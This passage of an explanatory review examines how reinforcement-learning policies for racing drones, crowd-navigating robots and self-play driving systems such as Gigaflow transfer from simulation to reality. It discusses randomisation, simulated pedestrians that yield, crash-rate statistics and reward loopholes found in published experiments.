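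Swift was also tested in simulation against an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with randomised physics, and a conventional planner that follows a precomputed fastest path. All three alternatives completed the track under ideal conditions, but none finished a lap once the simulator used realistic aerodynamics or realistic position errors. Swift finished in every setting, but it had the advantage of being the only one that had learned from the real flights. The others did better when given the same data on position errors, though Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

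This is a good reason to use real data, but the data came from the same drone on the same track. Kaufmann and colleagues say the errors depend on the environment, vehicle, track and sensors, so a new course would require new flights.

### Randomising the physics

Designers can also use domain randomisation instead of making the simulator's physics exact. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested how much randomisation a racing drone needs. They measured two quadcopters, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, and trained policies for each. At 20% randomisation, for example, they multiplied almost every physical parameter by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Each policy flew three real 12-second flights, the first on a full battery and the last on a nearly empty one.

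| Randomisation | 3-inch: gates in simulation | 3-inch: gates in reality | 5-inch: gates in simulation | 5-inch: gates in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |

The policies trained without randomisation were the fastest in simulation but almost useless in reality. They had crashed on only 0.6% and 2.0% of 1,000 simulated flights, so their simulated crash rates did not predict this failure. External cameras supplied the position in all of their real flights, which rules out poor vision as the cause. A policy trained on one exact set of physics can come to rely on details that the real drone doesn't share.

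More randomisation made the policies slower, and it protected them only within the chosen range. When Ferede and colleagues ran each drone's policies on the other drone in simulation, practically every flight ended in a crash, even with policies trained with 30% randomisation. A general policy, trained on ranges wide enough to include both drones, flew both real drones. So a designer still has to know roughly what the real vehicle is like. For cars, the obvious parameters to vary are friction and steering response. Researchers in Tartu varied both without giving the values to their driving policy.

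### The races in Abu Dhabi

Swift raced on a track that its developers had equipped with motion-capture cameras. The A2RL competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test, because the organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and an inertial sensor on each, and prohibited external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. The team trained its policy with domain randomisation of 40% or more for most parameters, and the policy sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

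The Delft drone won the competition's time trial, and its top speed on the track was 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). Another team's entry, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached 43 km/h in the time trial. The Delft drone then beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. ESA (2025), whose laboratory helped to develop this kind of controller, called this the first such win in an international competition.

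The Delft drone was plainly faster. In the semi-final it flew two laps of eleven gates in 16.59 seconds, and the best time by anyone else from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14 seconds. The win is a little less clear-cut because the published results give no finishing time for the human in the quarter-final or semi-final, and none for either drone in the final.

Bahnam and colleagues trained six policies for the event, ranging from cautious to aggressive. The most reliable completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or from work still in development. The policy that won the time trial completed five of seven. It crashed in the other two because hard turns and vibration overloaded the accelerometer, which made the position estimate wrong. The team changed the software to rely on predicted acceleration whenever the accelerometer was overloaded, and the next three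 flights succeeded.

They also compared the real flights with 100 simulated flights per policy. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the vision system. Crash rates matter more for safety. A designer who checks that lap times match the simulator may conclude that it is accurate, even though it misses the errors that cause crashes.

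A year later, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), an article published by the institute behind the drone, reports that they were level at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. TII Racing had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama. Dajani does not say how TII trained its controller, so the result is evidence about autonomous racing in general, not specifically about reinforcement learning.

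Other drones caused the most trouble in both years. In the 2025 four-drone race, the Delft drone, which could not detect other aircraft, hit another team's drone while lapping it. In the 2026 four-drone race that Dajani describes, two drones clipped gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished cleanly, although Fast Company Middle East says that year's multi-drone races showed advances in collision avoidance.

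### Where simulators and vehicles differ

The drone projects ran into several differences that would matter for any vehicle:

- **Delay.** Bahnam and colleagues assume that a camera image arrives 17 milliseconds late, and at 28 m/s the drone covers almost half a metre in that time. In their simulations, correcting for the delay cut the position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.
- **Actuator response.** Besides responding late, real motors have play in the gears and dead zones where small commands do nothing, as Aljalbout and colleagues note.
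- **Friction.** Wheels meet debris and surfaces with varying grip. A drone has the same problem with air, since drag at high speed is hard to model and turbulence is harder.
- **Sensor error.** Simulators often add the same kind of random noise to every reading, but real errors change with motion, temperature and light. In ten of the Delft team's flights, electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images. The drone completed one flight with half its images corrupted, but two of the ten ended in crashes.
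- **Lighting.** Swift's vision system assumes that the track looks the way it did in training. A TII researcher told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting could affect her team's cameras as well.

A policy can also learn to exploit such a difference. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from car racing. The simulator advances in separate time steps, and the steering can go from full left to full right between one step and the next, which no real steering system can do. The policy is rewarded for throttle and not penalised for swerving, so in simulation it can flick the wheel from side to side without losing reward. On a real car, the same commands cause a slalom.

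They added a penalty to remove the loophole. Each step normally earns up to 5 points for throttle, but a full reversal of the steering earns −2 instead. They then ran the policy on a one-tenth-scale car at 1 m/s, with another car driving into its path. In ten trials per direction, their better policy avoided 8 collisions from the right, 7 from the left and 6 head-on, compared with 7, 6 and 1 for a conventional controller. They cite earlier papers for the slaloming and do not report a test without the penalty, so these results don't show how much it helped. As printed, the penalty applies only to a swing between the two extremes, so a policy that steered 99% left and then 99% right would avoid it.

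The Delft team discovered a similar fault when motors overheated on real hardware. One of their early policies was switching the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum. Their simulator did not model motor temperature, so training did not penalise this behaviour. They added a penalty for large changes in motor command, but in both projects someone had to know about the fault before a penalty could fix it.

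### Why these drones could fly without a safety constraint

The crash penalties in drone racing are small. Ferede and colleagues gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 10 for hitting the ground or leaving the flight area. By the calculation that Knox and colleagues applied to cars, a drone that did either every ten metres would score about as well as one that hovered. The policies learned to fly well anyway, for the same reason as CaRL. A full simulated flight with the 3-inch drone returned about 78 points, so a drone that crashed halfway through missed roughly 39 points of further progress and also received the 10-point penalty. A drone must avoid crashing to finish a race quickly, so speed and safety conflict much less than they do near a pedestrian.

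The Delft policies were also trained with an implicit clearance rule. The real gates have an opening of 1.5 metres, but the simulated openings were only 0.40 to 0.55 metres wide, and the simulated drone was a single point. For the most reliable policy, passing more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the gate, sideways or vertically, counted as a crash. A real drone at that distance still has about 55 centimetres between its centre and the frame. Bahnam and colleagues thus trained their policies to keep clear of the frame without using a constrained algorithm. This worked because they knew in advance exactly where every obstacle would be.

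The fixed course also let Kaufmann and colleagues correct their simulator with 50 seconds of flight, because the races took place on the track where they had recorded the data. A car can have a detailed map of a street, but the map will not include cyclists who arrive later. The course had no bystanders, and the only other moving objects were drones, which neither Swift nor the Delft drone could detect. Swift lost as many races by hitting its opponent as by hitting a gate. A car that could not detect other road users would be unusable, however accurate its simulator.

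A car that detects it has lost track of its position can often brake, whereas a racing drone with the same fault has very little time before it hits something. Driving slowly also makes many of the differences listed above less serious. At 5 m/s, for example, a car travels less than 9 centimetres during a 17-millisecond delay.

The teams could also tolerate crashes and learn from them. After a crash, the Delft team repaired the drone, flew a lap with one of its safer policies to recalibrate the camera, and went back to the faster ones. Failures were so frequent that 43 flights were enough to roughly estimate the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in 500,000 km, its developers would need about 1.5 million km of driving without a crash, and every crash along the way could injure somebody.

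## Robots trained among simulated pedestrians who step aside

Unlike the racing drones, which flew on closed courses with nobody in the way, a delivery robot on a pavement needs a policy that has practised among people, and most of that practice has to happen in a simulator. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that learning to avoid others well takes thousands of millions of collisions with obstacles and pedestrians. The rule that moves the simulated pedestrians therefore affects what the policy learns. One common rule makes them very good at getting out of the way.

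### How a simulated pedestrian gives way

The rule is called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. At every update, each agent checks whether it is about to collide with a neighbour and calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. The agent makes part of that change and relies on the neighbour to make the rest. The calculation assumes the agent knows its neighbours' positions, velocities and shapes exactly.

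Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach the same spot at right angles, both at 1 m/s, and will collide unless one gets there a second before the other. If both follow ORCA and split the correction equally, the robot slows down to arrive half a second late and the pedestrian hurries to arrive half a second early. (ORCA agents can also steer, which this example ignores.)

If the robot holds its speed, the pedestrian corrects half of the remaining conflict at each update. After five updates, the pedestrian has made 97% of the correction and the robot has lost no time.

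The reward used in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a robot gains when pedestrians step aside. The robot received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. At 1 m/s, the discount factor shrinks rewards and penalties by 10% for each second before the robot receives them. A 10-second trip therefore returns 0.349, and a trip that takes half a second longer returns 0.331. If the pedestrian doesn't move and a collision ends the 10-second trip halfway, the return is −0.148.

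With only these terms, holding course has the higher expected return unless more than about 3.6% of pedestrians, or one in 28, fail to make way. In a crowd where everyone follows ORCA, almost everyone makes way, so training produces hardly any of the collisions that would discourage the robot from holding course. Driving policies can learn to rely on other drivers in the same way.

### The visible and the invisible robot

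Chen and colleagues tested their policies in two settings. In the *visible* setting, the simulated pedestrians avoid the robot as they avoid each other. In the *invisible* setting, they react only to each other, so the robot has to do all the avoiding.

Pedestrians start at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side, and the robot has to cross as well. The robot receives everyone's position, velocity and size, and it can change its velocity instantly. In the visible setting, the reward also includes a distance penalty, which Chen and colleagues removed in the invisible setting. If the smallest gap $d$ between the robot and any pedestrian during a step is under 0.2 metres, but they do not touch, the robot loses $0.1 - d/2$ points. The penalty is 0.05 points at 0.1 metres and falls to zero at 0.2 metres.

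They ran 500 test trips in each setting with five controllers: ORCA itself, which involves no learning; two earlier learned policies, CADRL and LSTM-RL; and two of their own, SARL and LM-SARL.

| Controller | Invisible: collided | Invisible: time | Visible: collided | Visible: time | Visible: share of time within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 57% | 10.86 s | 0% | 12.29 s | 0% |
| CADRL | 22% | 10.80 s | 3% | 10.82 s | 10% |
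| LSTM-RL | 3% | 11.82 s | 2% | 11.29 s | 5% |
| SARL | 0% | 10.55 s | 1% | 10.58 s | 2% |
| LM-SARL | 0% | 10.46 s | 0% | 10.59 s | 3% |

The ORCA row shows how badly a controller that relies on cooperation can do without it. ORCA collided on more than half of its trips among people who ignored it, and on none among people who did their share of the avoiding. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues gave ORCA an extra 10 centimetres of margin in the visible setting. It also does not show whether reinforcement learning produces the same reliance, since a programmer wrote that reliance into ORCA.

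The learned policies show no sign of exploiting the pedestrians. A policy that forced people aside should cross faster when people can see the robot, but SARL and LM-SARL were very slightly slower in that case. At 1 m/s, the speed implied by the reported returns, a straight 8-metre crossing takes 8 seconds, so both policies still spent more than two seconds avoiding people or waiting.

The distance penalty may be the reason. A single step at 10 centimetres from a pedestrian, halfway through a 10-second trip, lowers the return by about 0.03, more than the 0.018 the robot gains in the crossing example by leaving all the avoiding to the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues did not test a visible robot without the distance penalty, the case where exploitation would be most likely.

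### Why later simulators hide the robot

Chen and colleagues call the setting where pedestrians cannot see the robot a "clean testbed" for checking whether a policy can anticipate people's movements without influencing them. Their purpose was not to stop the policy from exploiting pedestrians who step aside, and they consider the visible setting more realistic.

Later researchers also worried that robots would exploit pedestrians who yield. In *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) hide the robot from the simulated pedestrians so that it does not learn "an extremely aggressive policy", which collects a high reward by forcing every human to yield. Li and Garcke (2026) give the same reason in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, explaining that the robot cannot exploit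 people's cooperation by driving aggressively if they do not react to it.

Both papers state this when describing the simulator, without a supporting citation or experiment. A direct test would train two policies under the same reward, one with a visible robot and one with an invisible robot, then run both among people who do not yield. Chen and colleagues had both settings but do not report training a policy in one and testing it in the other. The danger follows from how ORCA works, but for now it is better treated as a reason for a design choice than as a measured effect.

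Hiding the robot from the simulated pedestrians still leaves other flaws in the simulation that a policy can exploit. Li and Garcke used a standard benchmark in which 20 pedestrians walk around a 12-by-12-metre area, and they noticed that nothing kept the robot inside it. The robot could therefore avoid the crowd by going round it. It left the area in 16% of the successful trips by CrowdNav++, a later policy from Liu's group, and in 20% of those by Li and Garcke's own policy.

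They then added walls, counted touching one as a collision, and retrained the learned policies. CrowdNav++ reached its goal on 74.5% of trips, down from a published 87.0%, and their own policy went from 90.6% to 84.7%. (Their text claims a lead of 11.7 points over CrowdNav++ with the walls in place, but the figures in their table give 10.2.)

With the walls, the robot intruded on people's personal space at a rate of 8.5% under CrowdNav++ and 6.8% under the new policy. The average closest distance was almost the same, at 42 and 41 centimetres. Some intrusions may have come from pedestrians walking up to a robot they could not detect. The tests took place only in simulation, and Li and Garcke acknowledge that people who never react do not represent real encounters with a robot.

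### Recorded people, who cannot step aside

The closest thing to a test across settings uses recordings of real pedestrians. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) used a busy stretch of footage from the ETH dataset, a collection of pedestrian tracks. In each run, they replaced one person with the robot, which had the same start and destination, while everyone else moved as recorded. A passable route always existed because the removed person had walked it.

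Trautman and Patel retrained SARL in five simulated crowds and kept the version that did best, which was trained as Chen and colleagues had trained it. The table compares this version with the removed people, with Trautman and Patel's own planner, and with the dynamic window approach, a widely deployed planner. It covers 181 runs of about 10 metres.

| | Came within 21 cm | Came within 30 cm | Path over 25% longer than the person's |
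|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 1.6% | – |
| SARL | 17% | 37% | 1% |
| Trautman and Patel's planner | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Dynamic window approach | 24% | 35% | 48% |

The 21-centimetre threshold is the closest any two people came to each other in the recording. SARL, which had no collisions in Chen's invisible tests, came closer than that on about one run in six. Trautman and Patel attribute the better results in simulation to "overly flexible simulated humans". One of their earlier planners also had no collisions in a crowd simulator, but 17% of its runs on the recordings were unsafe.

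This supports the worry about simulated crowds only indirectly. Trautman and Patel do not say whether their SARL was visible to the pedestrians during training, so its close passes may come from differences in how people walk rather than from a learned reliance on being avoided. Recorded people also do not move aside for the robot, whereas real ones often would have. The recording is also biased because the other pedestrians had already made room for the person who was removed, which helps a robot that takes a similar route but not one that cuts a corner. SARL's paths were slightly shorter than the people's, averaging 8.3 metres compared with 8.7.

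### The freezing robot

If relying on people to make way is dangerous, a designer could assume that nobody will, but this tends to cause what Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd gets complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours although a usable path exists.

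Part of the cause is that when a planner predicts each person's path separately, its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, so it has to avoid a larger area around each person. Suppose that three seconds ahead it must avoid a circle with a radius of 1 metre around each person, or about 3.1 square metres. In a crowd with 0.3 people per square metre, these circles have a total area equal to 94% of the floor. Some overlap, but a continuous path between them is unlikely.

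Better prediction does not solve the problem. Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), gives the example of people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even a planner with exact predictions of where each person was heading would find no gap and send the robot round the whole group. The people would have let the robot through, but the planner cannot represent that.

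Trautman tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with a robot that moved at no more than 0.3 m/s. One planner predicted each person's movement separately and assumed no cooperation. The other modelled people and the robot making room for each other. Trautman walked behind the robot and stopped it when it came within a metre of a person or object and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. He counted those runs as unsafe.

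| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Expects cooperation | 108 | 19% |

So the more pessimistic planner was also less safe. Trautman writes that its robot "essentially believes itself invisible". The robot found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. Above 0.8 people per square metre, both planners nearly always failed. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), reports 488 runs in total, including runs with other planners and human drivers.

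This study is the best evidence here from encounters with real people. However, Trautman designed the cooperative planner and also decided when to stop the robot, and he acknowledges that his presence probably influenced the crowd. People can also step around a robot moving at 0.3 m/s more easily than around a faster one. Neither planner used reinforcement learning, so the study shows that a planner can freeze when it assumes people won't cooperate, but not that a policy will freeze if it was trained among simulated pedestrians who couldn't see the robot.

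However, a learned policy can freeze, as Trautman and Patel's attempts to retrain SARL showed on the same recordings, which had an average density of about 0.2 people per square metre.

| Crowd during training | People per m² | Path over 25% longer than the person's | Longest path, relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 people, mostly crossing | 0.5 | 71% | 23.8 times |
| Corridor, 15 people, random directions | 0.5 | 18% | 14.7 times |
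| Circle, 10 people | 0.2 | 10% | 4.3 times |
| Circle, 5 people (Chen's set-up) | 0.1 | 1% | 1.5 times |

A fifth version, trained in the corridor with only five people, came within 21 centimetres of somebody on 21% of runs. Training in denser crowds made the robot take long detours, and training in sparser ones made it pass too close to people.

Hiding the robot from simulated pedestrians does not make it freeze in every crowd. Chen's invisible robot crossed without trouble, but among only about 0.1 people per square metre. Liu and colleagues tested their policy among 10 to 20 pedestrians who ignored it, some standing in groups. As the number of people doubled, its average travel time rose only from 13.5 to 15.5 seconds, while CADRL's rose from 33 to 42 seconds. Even with 20 people, the density was only 0.14 per square metre, well below the densities at which Trautman's planners had difficulty.

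### Between the two assumptions

Several methods try to anticipate how people will respond. Trautman's cooperative planner treats the robot's path and everyone else's as one joint prediction:

$$p(\text{all paths}) \;\propto\; \psi(\text{all paths}) \times p(\text{robot}) \times \prod_i p(\text{person}_i)$$

Each $p$ is high for paths that the robot or person would be likely to take alone. The factor $\psi$ is close to zero when the robot's path collides with a person's and close to one when they stay apart. The planner searches for the most probable combination of paths and sends the robot along its path in that combination. When a person's path is uncertain, it can bend a long way with little loss of probability, so the planner predicts that the person will give way. It predicts much less yielding from someone who is clearly heading straight for the door.

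This model treats uncertainty about where people will go as their willingness to move. But a distracted person may be both hard to predict and unlikely to step aside. Trautman and Patel call their model of flexibility impoverished.

*Frozone* describes a more cautious method, which forecasts pedestrians' movements, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steers around it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* instead uses a reinforcement-learning policy to keep the robot moving, on the grounds that such a policy accounts for coordination between robot and human. But a policy that learns coordination from simulated pedestrians who always cooperate could learn to keep the robot on its course.

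Distance penalties are simpler, but their strength varies widely. In *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) penalise the robot for coming within a metre of a pedestrian, while Chen uses a distance of 20 centimetres and Liu uses 25. The table shows the penalty for one step as a share of the reward for reaching the goal.

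| Gap to the nearest pedestrian | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 25% | 200% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 50 cm | 0% | 0% | 5% |

None of these penalties depends on whether the robot or the pedestrian moved to avoid the other. If a pedestrian jumps back and leaves a gap of more than a metre, the robot loses nothing under any of the three rewards. A distance penalty therefore discourages close passes but still lets the robot make people move out of its way from further off. A wide penalty also makes going round a dense crowd more attractive, because at 0.8 people per square metre a robot can hardly stay a metre from everyone and loses reward even when it stands still.

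Designers can also vary how the simulated pedestrians move. Yao and colleagues trained one policy in four simulated environments at once. Pedestrians followed ORCA in two of them and the social force model in the other two, which moves people as if they were pulled toward their goals and pushed away from other people and obstacles. Yao and colleagues did not mix the two kinds of pedestrian in their tests because ORCA pedestrians collide with people who do not follow ORCA.

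Both kinds of pedestrian still try to avoid collisions, though in different ways. To discourage the robot from exploiting this, the crowd needs some people who do not react at all. Yao and colleagues mention earlier work that came closer, with pedestrians who either followed ORCA or walked straight ahead. Under Chen's reward, if the robot could not tell which pedestrians were unresponsive, one in 28 would be enough to cancel the gain from holding course in the crossing example. A much larger share would bring the crowd close to the invisible setting, where a robot may learn to wait for gaps that never open.

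## Driving policies trained against copies of themselves

The simulated pedestrians in the previous section followed rules that a programmer wrote, and a policy can come to depend on such rules. Self-play removes most of them. The policy being trained drives all or most of the vehicles in the simulator, so the traffic changes as the policy does, and a car that forces its way through meets other cars that have learned to do the same. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but a driving policy can learn to share the road with copies of itself and still fail to coordinate with people.

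### Gigaflow

The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human drivers. The training took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and cost under $5 per million km.

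Each simulated world has up to 150 vehicles on a stretched, skewed or mirrored version of one of eight CARLA maps. Every vehicle gets a random destination, often with waypoints. The policy receives the lanes, road edges and traffic lights, along with the positions, sizes and velocities of the 20 nearest vehicles, but not any other vehicle's destination or driving style.

The reward gives points for reaching waypoints and penalises collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw most of the reward weights at random for each vehicle in each episode. The policy receives its own vehicle's weights as an input, so one network can drive cautiously or recklessly. Some of the simulated drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

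The aim was a defensive driver that can stay safe without other people's cooperation, so up to 5% of the simulated vehicles occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. Most simulated crowds lack such unresponsive road users.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also kept every red light to 10 seconds or less, because longer waits discount later rewards more. Their discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and a 60-second wait by about 18%. Suppose a car can still earn 4 points from the waypoints ahead and would lose 0.5 for running the light. Waiting 10 seconds loses 0.13 points and waiting 60 seconds loses 0.72, so the car earns more by waiting at the short light and running the long one. They report that the trained policy also waits at longer lights. But running them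 would still earn more reward, and the policy waits only because it had no long lights in training from which to learn this.

They then ran the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks from other groups.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, long routes with staged hazards | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, short scenes from recorded driving | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, short scenes from recorded driving | 94.3 | 99.2 |

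This is an impressive result for one policy that had trained on none of the recorded data, but the abstract's claim that it drove "amidst human drivers" is too strong. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where human drivers were but are then controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. The scores are also little evidence that the policy obeys traffic rules, because nuPlan ignores red-light violations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the overall Waymax score, and the recorded human drivers get at most 99.07 on it, so it can hardly be used to tell better policies from this one.

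### What 3 million simulated kilometres show

In a different test, which produced Gigaflow's best-known figure, copies of the policy drove among themselves for long periods. On average, a car travelled more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it collided or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of one police-reported crash every 829,000 km or so, and one crash every 24,800 km in San Francisco.

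A standard rule shows what a safe record over some distance can prove. If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per km, the probability of driving $n$ km without one is about $e^{-rn}$. A rate is ruled out with 95% confidence if it would make a clean record less than 5% likely:

$$e^{-rn} < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Driving 3 million km without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, that a policy crashes less than once per million km.

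Gigaflow's figure is an average distance between incidents, not a distance driven without one, so its precision depends on the number of incidents observed. With a single incident in 3 million km, the upper limit on the incident rate would be about 4.7/$n$, or one incident per 630,000 km, which is worse than the American average for crashes. With 100 incidents, the average would be accurate to within about 20%. This uncertainty is easy to reduce because simulated driving is so cheap.

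It is much harder to show that the simulated traffic resembles the real thing, and the calculation holds only for the traffic in the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made that traffic easier for this test than it had been in training:

- Every car had the highest collision penalty and weights for careful driving.
- They removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and the random traffic lights.
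- The policy made 15 decisions per second instead of about three.
- They added 10 cm to each side of the vehicle size that the policy perceives, which works as a clearance rule, like the undersized gates in the drone simulator.
- Every vehicle was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so the streets had no pedestrians or cyclists.

Suppose that one kilometre in 100,000 on real streets includes something the simulator never produces, such as a child running out from behind a van, and the policy crashes in one in ten of these cases. That adds one crash per million km, which no amount of simulated driving would reveal. Even if the policy otherwise matched its simulated record, it would crash once every 750,000 km, more often than the American average.

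The Waymax results show that the policy's safety record among copies of itself does not carry over to other traffic, even in simulation. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They blamed most of the others on erratic behaviour by the IDM cars or on scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. Each scene is under 100 metres long, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. Counting only those five collisions, the policy crashed at least once every 880 km or so, over 3,000 times as often as among careful copies. This isn't an estimate of the crash rate on a real road, since the scenes include many difficult interactions and some faulty data.

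The simulator's own errors also matter when incidents are this rare. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that rare software bugs came to cause most of the collisions and road departures in training. The simulator counted some cars as leaving the road when they crossed gaps of less than a millimetre in the map. The researchers repeatedly watched recordings of the incidents, fixed the bugs and trained again.

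### A policy for the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, of the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in their city. They did not match its benchmark scores, but they examined the failures one by one, so their paper is more informative about safety than many papers with better results.

The policies trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode takes place in an area of 200 by 200 metres, lasts 20 to 40 seconds and has 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses. A tenth of these start parked by the road. Up to 48 additional vehicles never move. Pedestrians cross the road on fixed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere, and do not react to cars. The traffic lights are off in half the episodes and change at random in the rest.

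The policy receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, but not whether an object is a car or a person, because the perception software on the real car cannot tell them apart. Early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so Sisask and colleagues limited the tyres' grip. They also used domain randomisation, varying how strongly each car responds to steering and throttle by up to 10% either way. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, where the cars respond differently.

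The reward closely follows Gigaflow's. The table lists the main terms, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $C$ is a weight drawn at random for each car.

| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +1 | +0.25 |
| Collision | −($C$ + 0.1$v$), $C$ from 0 to 3 | −$C$(1 + 0.1$v$), $C$ from 0 to 1 |
| Leaving the road | −$C$, from 0 to 3 | −$C$(1 + 0.1$v$), $C$ from 0 to 1 |
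| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −$C$, from 0 to 1 | −$C$, from 0 to 1 |
| Driving against the lane at 10 m/s, per second | up to −0.28 | up to −0.25 |
| Moving faster than 2.5 m/s along the lane, per second | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |

Both also reward staying near the lane centre and penalise harsh acceleration. Gigaflow adds small penalties for reversing and for taking time.

At the highest Tartu setting, a collision at 10 m/s loses a car 2.0 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, the most a car has in one episode. If $C$ is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the episode for that car, so it loses the reward for any waypoints it has not yet reached. The penalty alone would make driving worthwhile as long as the car crashed less than once every 400 metres, by the calculation that Knox and colleagues applied to other driving rewards. As with CaRL, losing the remaining waypoints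 further encourages a policy that can already drive to avoid collisions.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks for eight to ten days each on one graphics processor. One uses the Deep Sets architecture, which Gigaflow's network resembles, and the other is a Transformer. Both have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The Transformer runs more slowly, so it trained on only 57 years of driving, compared with 630 for the Deep Sets model.

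### How the Tartu policy broke the rules

Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum for testing, which gave the policy the strongest incentive to drive safely that its training allowed. The table compares the Transformer with Gigaflow on CARLA's long routes, and its last four rows show infraction rates.

| | Tartu Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 23 | 92 |
| Route completed | 67% | 99% |
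| Collisions with vehicles | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Red lights | 2.82 | 0.04 |
| Stop signs | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The Tartu policy collided about as rarely as Gigaflow but broke far more rules. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, which accounts for much of the difference between their scores.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the violations and ran further tests on the Tartu map. They found the following:

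| Situation | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| 110 red-light violations | 84%: crossed the line legally, but the light changed before the car was fully in the intersection |
| | 16%: used the oncoming lane to get round the red line |
| 117 stop-sign violations | 62%: did not stop, with nobody to give way to |
| | 24%: stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign |
| | 14%: did not stop and created danger |
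| Pedestrian walking over a crosswalk | 71%: passed behind the pedestrian |
| | 14%: stopped |
| | 15%: drove across in front |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 39%: stopped |

Most of the red-light violations come from a difference in scoring. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully in the intersection when the light turns red, which the policy was never trained to avoid.

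The other 16%, about 18 cases, are reward hacking. The stop line in the simulator covers only the lane that enters the intersection, so a car can swerve into the oncoming lane, go around the line and drive through on red without a penalty. This is probably more dangerous than running the light in the correct lane, because the car may also meet oncoming traffic as it leaves the intersection.

The reward discourages driving against a lane, but not enough. If the simulator measures the car's direction relative to the oncoming lane, the car loses at most 0.5 points for two seconds there, half the penalty for crossing the red line. A constraint on the number of red lines crossed would not have closed this loophole either, because the car crosses none.

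Sisask and colleagues deliberately left stop signs out of the reward because the Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, and they did not want the car to stop when nobody was coming. Most of the violations in CARLA were therefore intended behaviour. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, the missing reward was dangerous.

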